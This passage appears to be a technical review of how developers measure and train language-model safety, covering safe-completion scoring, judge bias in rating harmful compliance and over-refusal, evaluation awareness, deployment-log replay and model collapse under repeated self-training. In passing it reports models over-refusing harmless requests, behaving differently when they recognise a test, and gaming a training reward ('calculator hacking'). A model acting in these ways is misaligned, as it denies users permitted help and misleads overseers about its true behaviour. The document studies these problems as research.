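A response can earn a high helpfulness score by fulfilling the request or by serving the user's underlying goal in a safer way. Invented scores for a dual-use request show the effect:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
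| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A limited answer scores far higher than either extreme. It gives a harmless user some help while giving little away to a harmful one. The last row shows that when the scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness can make up for a minor breach of the safety policy. A steeper penalty for minor breaches would reduce that risk but push the model back toward refusing.

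OpenAI tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. It trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completions and the other with refusals. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found its responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

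Safe-completion training also seems to make the remaining failures less serious. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, with o3. On prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safety training may not explain the whole gap. The helpfulness scale also favours the new method because, much like the training, it gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and rewards useful alternatives. The human reviewers are a better check because they did not use OpenAI's policy.

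*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, casts doubt on whether keeping an answer high-level makes it safer. It tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. A language model graded the answers and judged 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Leaving out the steps did not help much if the answer still explained which weaknesses to exploit. When models instead turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail, only 19% of answers were judged unsafe. The models may have chosen this response for easier prompts, so the difference could overstate its benefit. Most of the 20 models came from developers other than OpenAI, so the 58% does not measure how well OpenAI's method works.

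Adding a third kind of response does not remove the need to judge where the boundary lies. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five wordings of every dual-use prompt. On average, a model answered all five safely for 53% of the prompts, all five unsafely for 21%, and gave a mixture for 25%. They then showed the models the prompts that had produced unsafe answers and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had not given one the first time. More examples of harmful and harmless requests may do little to correct this failure, because the model can already identify the request as one that needs care but does not respond accordingly.

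## Whether errors can be measured well enough to steer training

A developer who chooses training data by a model's errors can only estimate the true error rates. The estimates depend on which prompts the developer tested, how accurately a judge labelled the responses, and which categories the developer tested most. A mistake in any of these can give the next batch the wrong mix of examples, even if every example is correct.

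### Chance differences between samples

Suppose that a model's true rates are 6% harmful compliance and 4% over-refusal. The proportional rule should then fill a batch of 1,000 with 600 harmful prompts and 400 look-alike benign ones. If the developer tests $n$ prompts of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0948}{n}}.$$

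With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the measured gap is 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of 2 points. On average, the test would produce 12 harmful answers and 8 needless refusals, but in about 15% of such tests the refusals would outnumber the harmful answers. For example, a result of 9 harmful answers and 11 needless refusals would change the batch to 450 harmful prompts and 550 benign ones.

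For the true gap to equal two standard errors, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.0948}{0.02^2} \approx 950$$

prompts in each direction. Only about 2% of tests this size would get the order wrong, but half of them would still measure a gap smaller than two standard errors. An 80% chance of a clear result takes about 1,900 prompts in each direction.

Safer models need more testing. With true rates of 0.6% and 0.4%, the same calculation gives about 9,950 prompts in each direction. Sampling more rollouts per prompt helps only partly, because it improves the estimate for each prompt but does not make the set of prompts more representative.

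### When the judge reverses the direction

Testing more prompts does not correct a judge's bias. Suppose true harmful compliance is 3% and true over-refusal is 6%, so the next batch should favour benign prompts. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of correct responses it labels as failures.

| | Harm judge | Refusal judge |
|---|---|---|
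| True error rate | 3% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Real failures caught, as a share of all responses | 2.70% | 5.70% |
| False alarms, as a share of all responses | 4.85% | 0.47% |
| Reported error rate | 7.55% | 6.17% |

Harmful compliance now appears to be the larger problem, so the proportional rule would select 550 harmful prompts and 450 benign ones. The true error rates would give 333 and 667. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

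If $\theta$ is the true error rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate, the judge reports a rate of

$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. In the example it recovers both true rates:

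$$\frac{0.0755 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.03, \qquad \frac{0.0617 - 0.005}{0.95 - 0.005} = 0.06.$$

Lee and colleagues also show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The harm judge in the example overstates harmful compliance whenever the true rate is below 33%. If training removed both errors, the harm judge would still report a rate of 5% and the other judge 0.5%, so the proportional rule would give harmful prompts 91% of the next batch. Without the correction, a developer could keep training a model to refuse after it has stopped giving any harmful answers.

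The correction requires people to label some responses, so that the developer can estimate $s$ and $f$. With $n$ test responses, $m_0$ human-labelled correct responses and $m_1$ human-labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

With 200 labelled safe answers, uncertainty about the harm judge's false positive rate alone gives the corrected estimate of 3% a standard error of 1.8 points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 2,500 labelled safe answers. Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity matters much less when failures are rare, and with 50 labelled harmful answers it would contribute only 0.15 points. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels according to which of the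 judge's error rates adds more uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by a small number. Reusing the same human labels for another model also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. This assumption may not hold under repeated training, since each round can change how the model writes. The correction also adjusts only the overall rate, so it cannot identify which flagged responses are false alarms. In the example, 64% of the responses flagged as harmful are false alarms.

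### How accurate current judges are

Recent audits suggest that judges recognise refusals more reliably than harmful answers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, with those of two people on 185 responses to harmful requests. The judges matched the human reference on refusal for 182 and 183 responses respectively, and on harm for 178 and 177. On harm, they raised six and seven false alarms, and each missed one harmful answer. The published agreement statistics imply that about 15 of the responses were harmful, which puts the judges' false positive rates near 4%.

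The choice of judge can matter far more than these figures suggest. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, switching judges raised measured harmful compliance on the same responses from 6.4% to 17.4%, even though the two judges agreed on refusal 97.9% of the time. The gap was much smaller in the main experiment, at about 7% against 8.5% for the same target model.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts and the same instructions. The judges sorted each response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish:

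| Judge | Compliance | Anything but refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The three smallest conventional models often labelled harmful answers as evasions, especially when the answers were written as fiction or historical accounts. On another 900 responses, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.0% of the time because most responses were plain refusals. A judge can therefore have high overall agreement while missing nearly every failure. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge uses each label, which exposes the problem without human labelling.

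These judges missed harmful answers, whereas those in the study by Zhou and colleagues mostly raised false alarms. A developer can't assume that a harm judge errs in a particular direction. Even the reference judge may have been too lenient. Human annotators rated only 99 of the first 900 responses, but they put compliance at 27.1%, compared with 16.5% for the reference judge on the same items.

Accuracy can fall further on the responses that matter most for error-directed selection. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to harmful requests, most of them modified by automated attacks. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four specialised judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The labelled responses were all ones that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so the result doesn't describe performance on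 ordinary responses. But a developer mining for failures would collect flagged responses like these. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmless, although the percentages printed beside those counts are reversed.

The judges also agreed almost unanimously on some types of request but were wrong. A majority vote, like the one Gupta and colleagues took among three judges, does not remove mistakes the judges share.

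Other audits found better results. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o matched human labels on 103 of 132 responses, in a sample weighted toward cases where judges disagreed. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) reports 91.5% sensitivity and a 4.2% false positive rate for Qwen3-32B, close to the rates for the harm judge in the worked example. That sample contained roughly equal numbers of responses the judge had labelled harmful and harmless, so these rates may not hold where harmful answers are rare.

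Refusal judges often mistake partial help for refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges matched the human majority on 45 of 50 responses. All five errors were among the 30 responses that people did not consider refusals, an error rate of about 17%, compared with 0.5% in the example. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in 7 of 8 disagreements, in a sample chosen to include difficult cases.

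People also find these responses hard to classify. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators agreed with each other on 90.5% of 200 responses, while GPT-4o matched their consensus on 94.0% and a specialised refusal judge on 90.0%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.5% of responses. The disputed responses asked for clarification, or mentioned a limitation and then offered some help. Safe-completion training encourages such limited answers, so a refusal judge might report more over-refusal after this training even if the model had become more helpful.

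### Testing where failures turned up before

The choice of what to test can also distort measurement. To save effort, a developer might focus on the categories where earlier tests found the most failures. The developer then records even more failures in those categories, partly because they are tested more.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process for software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes. They represented it as draws from an urn of coloured balls, which works equally well for two categories of prompt, A and B. Each ball represents a recorded failure, red for A and black for B. The developer draws a ball at random, tests a prompt from that category and returns the ball. If the model fails, the developer adds another ball of the same colour.

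Let $x$ be the share of red balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the true failure rates. The probability that the next ball added is red is

$$\frac{x\,\lambda_A}{x\,\lambda_A + (1-x)\,\lambda_B}.$$

When the true rates are equal, this probability is $x$. Nothing pulls the share back toward one half, so early luck persists. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the share usually ends up between about 39% and 61%. The developer does not learn in either case that the categories are equally difficult.

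When the true rates differ, the probability of adding a ball for the worse category is always higher than that category's current share, so its share tends toward 100%. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, two areas have rates of 10% and 11%, and all visits eventually go to the area with the 11% rate.

The category with the higher failure rate can take a long time to dominate. If we ignore chance and start with ten balls of each colour, the category with an 11% failure rate has only about 65% of the balls after 15,000 recorded failures. With rates of 4% and 12%, the worse category has about 96% after just over 1,000 failures. The runaway effect is therefore a practical concern mainly when the rates are far apart, and in that case the developer at least concentrates on the right category.

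The remedy is to correct for how often each category was tested. Suppose that 90% of 1,000 tests go to category A, which has a failure rate of 10%, and the rest to category B, which has a rate of 11%. The developer would find about 90 failures in A and 11 in B. Dividing each count by its share of the tests gives 100 and 110, which are in the right proportion. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same result by discarding records. If 90% of visits go to an area, they drop 90% of the incidents discovered there. The probabilities of adding a ball for A and B then become

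$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x,$$

whose ratio is $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ whatever the current share. In their simulations with crime data from Oakland, the uncorrected urn sent all police to one of two areas, when the underlying rates called for 56.7%. The corrected urn settled near the right share.

Independent reports also help. When the urn includes crimes that residents report, weighted the same as those police discover, the paper's formula gives that area about 60%. A developer could get similar protection by testing a random sample of prompts alongside the targeted ones.

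The correction does not make up for a shortage of tests. In the example, the count of 11 failures in category B could easily have been 8 or 14, making the corrected figure 80 or 140. Each category therefore needs a minimum amount of testing, just as it needs a minimum share of the training data.

The comparison with policing is limited because visits in the urn model do not reduce crime, while training on a category should reduce its failures. The developer may then shift attention to another category. A category the developer has stopped testing can still get worse unnoticed, and these missed errors may accumulate over several rounds.

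### What a high loss can mean

Some methods measure errors without a judge, using the model's loss on training targets. As with excess loss, it is hard to tell material the model hasn't learned from material that is inherently hard to predict or has faulty targets. *DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) adds that the loss on a short text can be high by chance.

DomainPilot tries to separate these causes by averaging the loss over each category, or domain, and following it during training. Averaging over thousands of tokens reduces the effect of individual outliers. The method then fits a curve to each domain's loss:

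$$L_i(D) = a_i D^{-\alpha_i} + b_i,$$

where $D$ is the number of training steps, $a_i$ is the part of the loss that training can remove, $\alpha_i$ sets how fast it falls, and $b_i$ is the level at which it settles. A loss well above $b_i$ and still falling suggests unlearned material, so more examples should help. A loss that has levelled off at a high $b_i$ suggests that more of the same examples would do little.

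The curve cannot show why the loss has levelled off. Suppose that 10% of the targets for a certain type of harmful prompt are wrongly labelled as helpful answers. If the model only has to predict whether the target is a refusal, the lowest average loss it can reach is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33.$$

Suppose instead that every label is correct, but 10% of the prompts deserve an answer for reasons the model cannot detect from the text. The lowest achievable loss is the same, but the developer should add context to the prompts rather than correct labels, as in the first case. Zhang leaves the problem of telling noise from genuine difficulty to future work.

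The rule that DomainPilot uses to set new shares makes the problem worse. It multiplies each domain's old share by a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{h_i}{h_{\text{max}}} \cdot \frac{\alpha_{\text{max}}}{\alpha_i} \cdot \frac{b_i}{b_{\text{min}}}.$$

$h_i$ is the gap between a domain's current loss and $b_i$, and the labels "max" and "min" mark the highest and lowest values among the domains. The first factor works much like excess loss, but the last factor gives more data to domains whose loss settles at a high level. If the loss settles at 0.4 for refusals and 1.9 for helpful answers, and each domain is 0.1 above its own level and learning equally fast, helpful answers get a score 4.75 times as high. A domain full of wrong labels would also get a higher score, for the same reason.

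Zhang fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the original and adjusted shares. With the same amount of data, the score rose from 23.2 to 27.0 on a programming test and from 54.5 to 58.1 on a tool-use test. The curves fit poorly, explaining 18% to 64% of the variation in loss. In four of the five domains with published results, the fitted $a_i$ is so close to zero that the curve is practically flat, which makes $\alpha_i$ a poor measure of learning speed. The training data included a safety domain, but the paper reports neither its curve nor any safety test. The gains suggest that the new shares suited this model better, but they don't show that the method can distinguish unlearned material from bad labels.

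### Deployment logs and test suites

Even accurate labels on a test suite may not reflect how a model behaves in use, because models can often recognise a test and may then behave differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias.

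Suppose a model complies with 6% of harmful prompts in use but only 3% of those it recognises as tests, and wrongly refuses 4% of harmless prompts in both settings. The proportional rule should give harmful prompts 600 of the 1,000 places in a batch, but it would give them only 429 if it used the test results.

How often models recognise tests is unclear. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, but notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Most of this work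 concerns bias, cheating or deception, so it is uncertain how recognising a test affects over-refusal.

Deployment logs contain real requests, which give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these logs. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next response. A judge then measures how often the responses show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers repeat the measurement on the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series. The models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real use.

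Williams and colleagues compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate in use changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts, which is close to chance. A test set built from past failures may therefore be useful for stress-testing a model but a poor guide to whether its failures are becoming more common.

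The same judge made the predictions and checked them, so a consistent bias in its labels would not show up as a prediction error. The 20 categories cover disallowed content and misaligned actions such as deceiving the user, and the study did not compare harmful compliance with over-refusal. For GPT-5.4, predictions from the replayed conversations were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

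Logs also have gaps. This study excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A developer who looks only at conversations flagged by a monitor sees even less, because the sample omits any failures the monitor misses. Williams and colleagues avoided that problem by sampling conversations uniformly.

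Finding rare failures by uniform sampling takes many conversations. The study's largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The study predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 from replayed conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the model's tools accurately. Even at the higher rate, a random sample of 950 conversations would most likely contain no cases. Prompts written to provoke a failure find it much faster, but they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

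## Whether repeated rounds improve a model or compound its mistakes

A judge's errors distort the batch they occur in, and they can carry over to later rounds because the model trained on that batch writes the responses that the developer measures and corrects next. Repeated rounds can harm a model even when every label is right, because each batch is only a finite sample of what the model could have written.

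### Refitting a model to its own samples

The simplest case of model collapse uses a normal (Gaussian) distribution as the model. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new mean and variance by maximum likelihood, discard the old model and repeat. The fitted variance is slightly too low on average, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean instead of the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma_t^2 = 0.99\,\sigma_t^2 \qquad \text{for } n = 100.$$

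After 50 rounds the expected variance is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61% of the original, and after 200 rounds it is 13%. The median after 50 rounds is only about 36%, because a few runs that keep much more of their variance raise the average. The fitted mean also drifts, usually by a little over half of the original standard deviation. Each refit adds only a small error, but the errors accumulate because the later samples contain no new information about the original distribution that could correct them.

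Rare cases disappear in the same way. Suppose 1% of the prompts a model generates are harmless questions about poisons. A batch of 100 prompts will contain none of these questions 37% of the time. A model that was trained on such a batch and reproduced it exactly would never generate such a question again.

Adding fresh real data in each round limits the loss of variance. If each sample has a 10% chance of coming from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting value, no matter how many rounds follow. This happens because the real samples pull the model back more strongly the further it has drifted, while the noise in each round stays about the same size. Real data kept from the start also provides a fixed reference, but any sampling errors in it are repeated every round. For safety training, the equivalent is a set of real user requests with answers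 that people have checked.

### Errors that the judge never detects

Error-directed training adds the risk that errors the judge misses will grow while the ones it detects shrink. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 10 points of error. The judge detects 8, which training halves each round, and misses 2, which grow by 10% per round.

| Round | Measured error | Undetected error | True error |
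|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

After three rounds the measured error is 1 and the true error is 3.7, but the model is still much better than it was at the start. From the fifth round the true error rises while the measured error keeps falling, so a developer with no other test would think the model was still improving.

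The result depends on the assumption that undetected errors grow. They would shrink if the corrections generalised to them. But training on detected failures rewards any change that stops the judge from detecting them, so it can favour failures that the judge misses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern that alignment research done by AI agents could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident.

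### How much real data a loop needs

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out exactly how error accumulates in a very simple language model. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token in one fixed context. In round $t$ it trains on $n_t$ samples, of which a share $\alpha_t$ is fresh real data and the rest comes from the previous model. If $R_t$ is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true probabilities, then

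$$R_t = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n_t}\Big)(1-\alpha_t)^2\,R_{t-1} + \frac{n_0 R_0}{n_t}.$$

The first term is error inherited from the previous model, which real data dilutes. The second is the sampling noise in the new batch. With 100 samples in every round and a constant share of real data, the error settles at these levels:

| Fresh real data | Long-run error, as a multiple of the first model's |
|---|---|
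| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 34 |
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

Without real data, the error rises to that of a model that always produces the same token. Keeping 10% real data prevents this, but the error still rises to five times its original level. While the batch size stays fixed, no later model has a lower expected error than the first. If the batches keep growing and the share of real data stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the error falls to zero.

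Bakshi and Chakraborty also consider a filter that tries to remove synthetic examples. If it wrongly discards a share $e_1$ of the real examples and lets through a share $e_2$ of the synthetic ones, the real share becomes

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha(1-e_1)}{\alpha(1-e_1) + (1-\alpha)\,e_2}.$$

If a batch of 1,000 examples includes 100 real ones, a filter that discards 10% of the real examples and passes 20% of the synthetic ones keeps 90 real and 180 synthetic examples. This raises the real share from 10% to 33% but shrinks the batch to 270, and smaller batches are noisier. By the recurrence above, the long-run error is 6.6 times the first model's with the filter and 5.2 times without it. If the developer collects enough data to refill the batch to 1,000 after filtering, the long-run error falls to 1.8 times the first model's. An imperfect filter therefore helps here only if there is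 enough data to replace what it removes. This filter also sorts examples by origin, whereas a safety verifier sorts them by quality and is meant to keep good synthetic answers.

A developer who keeps the data from every round must also decide how to weight the rounds. The obvious choice is to count all examples equally. (This is equal weighting across rounds, which is separate from equal-share mixing across categories.) Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied the choice for the simplest estimation problem, finding the mean of a distribution. After the first round, a share $c$ of each new pool is synthetic and centred on the previous estimate. If $V_t$ is the variance of the estimate after $t$ rounds, as a multiple of its variance after one, equal weighting gives

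$$V_t = \Big(\frac{t-1+c}{t}\Big)^2 V_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t^2}.$$

The alternative that they analysed gives each later round a weight of $1-c$ relative to the first. Both schemes can be worked out for ten rounds:

| Synthetic share of later rounds | Variance, equal weights | Variance, first round favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.55 | 1.00 |

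Ten rounds of equal weighting give a worse estimate than the first round alone when 90% of the later data is synthetic. At 50%, equal and optimal weighting hardly differ. Amin and colleagues prove that equal weighting is suboptimal once the synthetic share passes a threshold below 100%. When the later rounds are entirely synthetic, the variance under equal weighting approaches $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64). This is far better than collapse, so most of the benefit comes from retaining the original data, even when the weights are suboptimal.

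Results can be worse in classification, where repeatedly choosing the rule that best fits all the data can stall at a fixed error rate if more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. Where the old model is wrong, most of the new labels repeat its mistake, so the best-fitting rule repeats it too. The paper constructs other algorithms that avoid this at any level of contamination, but the analysis leaves out how much computation they need.

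Both papers assume that the learner can't tell real examples from synthetic ones. A developer who runs a training loop knows which are which and can check the synthetic ones, so these results describe what happens without such checks.

### A verifier's bias sets the limit

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, added a verifier. Their model is a linear regression, $y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi$, with unknown parameters $\theta^\star$ and random noise $\xi$. The verifier has its own idea of the parameters, centred on $\theta_c$. It accepts a synthetic example if

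$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \leq r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

where a smaller $r$ makes it more selective and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. In each round the current model generates examples, the verifier filters them, and the next model trains only on those it accepted.

Filtering can improve the model in the short term by removing examples far from the truth. This reduces variance, and with a good enough verifier the reduction outweighs the bias that filtering introduces. In the long term, the model converges to $\theta_c$, and stricter filtering changes only how fast it gets there. The early gains therefore level off and may reverse unless the verifier is unbiased.

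The following invented example applies this to refusals. Let 0 be the right strictness, and suppose that the judge's standard corresponds to 1, slightly too strict. A model starts at −4, much too lax, and each round halves its distance from the judge's standard:

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | −4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The model is closest to the right strictness after two rounds, and every later round makes it refuse too much. Smaller steps would fix overshoot between rounds, but here they would only delay the excessive refusals.

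Yi and colleagues tested the theory on small generative models. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Verification made the digits sharp, close to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without it they degraded badly and lost variety. Results from a small language model that summarised news articles were also consistent with the theory. A verifier can evidently add information that the model lacked, but training can't take the model beyond the verifier's bias.

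### Putting the effort into the hardest prompts

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same Google group, bears more directly on error-directed selection. It uses ideas from boosting to show when focusing effort on the hardest prompts avoids collapse. In each round, the current model answers every prompt $k$ times, and a quality check keeps a correct answer if there is one. Prompts with no correct answer go to an outside labeller, which could be a person or another model. The labeller can be weak as long as it answers at least a fraction $\beta$ of those prompts correctly, and nobody has to know which of its answers are correct. The model is then trained on both sets of answers, along with the data from earlier rounds.

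If the unchecked answers receive a total weight of $\varepsilon$ in each round, the final model answers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the prompts correctly, with high probability, after about

$$T = \frac{\log(2/\varepsilon) + 2}{\beta} + 1$$

rounds, provided that $k$ is large enough. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a target error of 5%, that is 58 rounds. The proof works because the labeller corrects a tenth of the remaining failures each time, and the model can then reproduce those corrections, pass the quality check and keep them. After 20 rounds, about 12% of the prompts remain unsolved.

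The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the quality check never makes a mistake, the labeller keeps its success rate even when only the hardest prompts remain, and the model exactly reproduces the distribution of answers in its training data. Under the third assumption, the model learns each prompt separately, so teaching it to refuse a harmful request can't make it refuse a harmless one that resembles it. That side effect is the main difficulty in safety training. The first assumption also fails in practice, because safety judges make mistakes.

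The experiments are valuable because they include the right control. Amin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programs (MBPP), with answers that a computer could check. In one version the labeller worked on the prompts that the model had failed. In the control it worked on the same number of random prompts. The table shows the version with the better labelled data, and accuracy on the training problems is for a single attempt:

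| Training | Mathematics, training | Mathematics, test | Programs, training | Programs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.7% | 27.4% |
| Model's own answers, unchecked | 13.9% | 15.3% | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| Correct answers only | 49.7% | 37.1% | 62.6% | 32.0% |
| Plus labels for random prompts | 54.2% | 42.0% | 59.9% | 33.4% |
| Plus labels for failed prompts | 57.4% | 44.6% | 69.0% | 32.8% |

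Training the model on its own unchecked answers made it worse on both tests, and keeping only the correct answers reversed the decline. Directing the labeller to prompts the model had failed raised accuracy on the training problems by 3 points in mathematics and 9 in programming. On new problems, the gain was 2.6 points in mathematics, but in programming the random control scored 0.6 points higher. With noisier labels, focusing on failed prompts raised accuracy by 1.2 points in mathematics and lowered it by 0.2 in programming. Amin and colleagues call random selection "a strong baseline".

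One multi-round comparison, though not on safety, gave error-directed and random selection equal effort. Focusing on the prompts a model had failed helped it fit those prompts but had at most a small benefit on new ones. Checking the answers mattered far more than choosing the prompts.

### Code models that review their own work

Results can be worse when the check is weaker. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned code models on programs that the models had written, using 5,000 programs in each round. Some runs selected programs without review, and others used fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiles and meets simple quality rules. In the rest, the model reviewed its own programs, and they were selected either by how predictable they were to the model or by its yes-or-no verdict.

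Every version ended below its starting point on the programming benchmarks. The outside checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Self-review could look good early on but later stop filtering. In the clearest case, the model's approval of its own programs rose while their correctness fell.

The paper's account of this failure treats review as reweighting. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes program $y$ for task $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the probability that the review accepts it, the accepted programs follow

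$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,r(x,y')}.$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's programs are correct. If a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the faulty ones, 82% of the accepted programs are correct. Unlike a fixed outside check, the reviewer could drift until it accepts 90% of both. The acceptance rate would then be higher, but only 60% of the accepted programs would be correct, the same as without review.

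But a fixed check can still test the wrong thing. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer, which probably explains much of the contrast with the Gemma experiment, where the checks tested the answer itself. The models and training also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In safety training, searching for refusal phrases has the same weakness as the compile check. It can show that a response is worded as a refusal, but not that the request should have been refused.

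Repeated training may make a model's answers less varied even when the check on them is correct. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) described "self-improvement reversal", in which models trained repeatedly on problem-solving tasks scored higher on benchmarks but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The Gemma results are a mild example. Training on correct answers alone raised the share of programming problems that the model solved in one attempt from 22.7% to 62.6%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell slightly, from 69.8% to 69.0%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, without solving new ones. Adding the labeller's answers to failed prompts raised the 32-attempt share to 84.0%, which supports directing outside help to failures.

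These studies cover mathematics, code and small models. FATE, the closest equivalent in safety training, ran for only two rounds, which is too few to show whether its gains would last.

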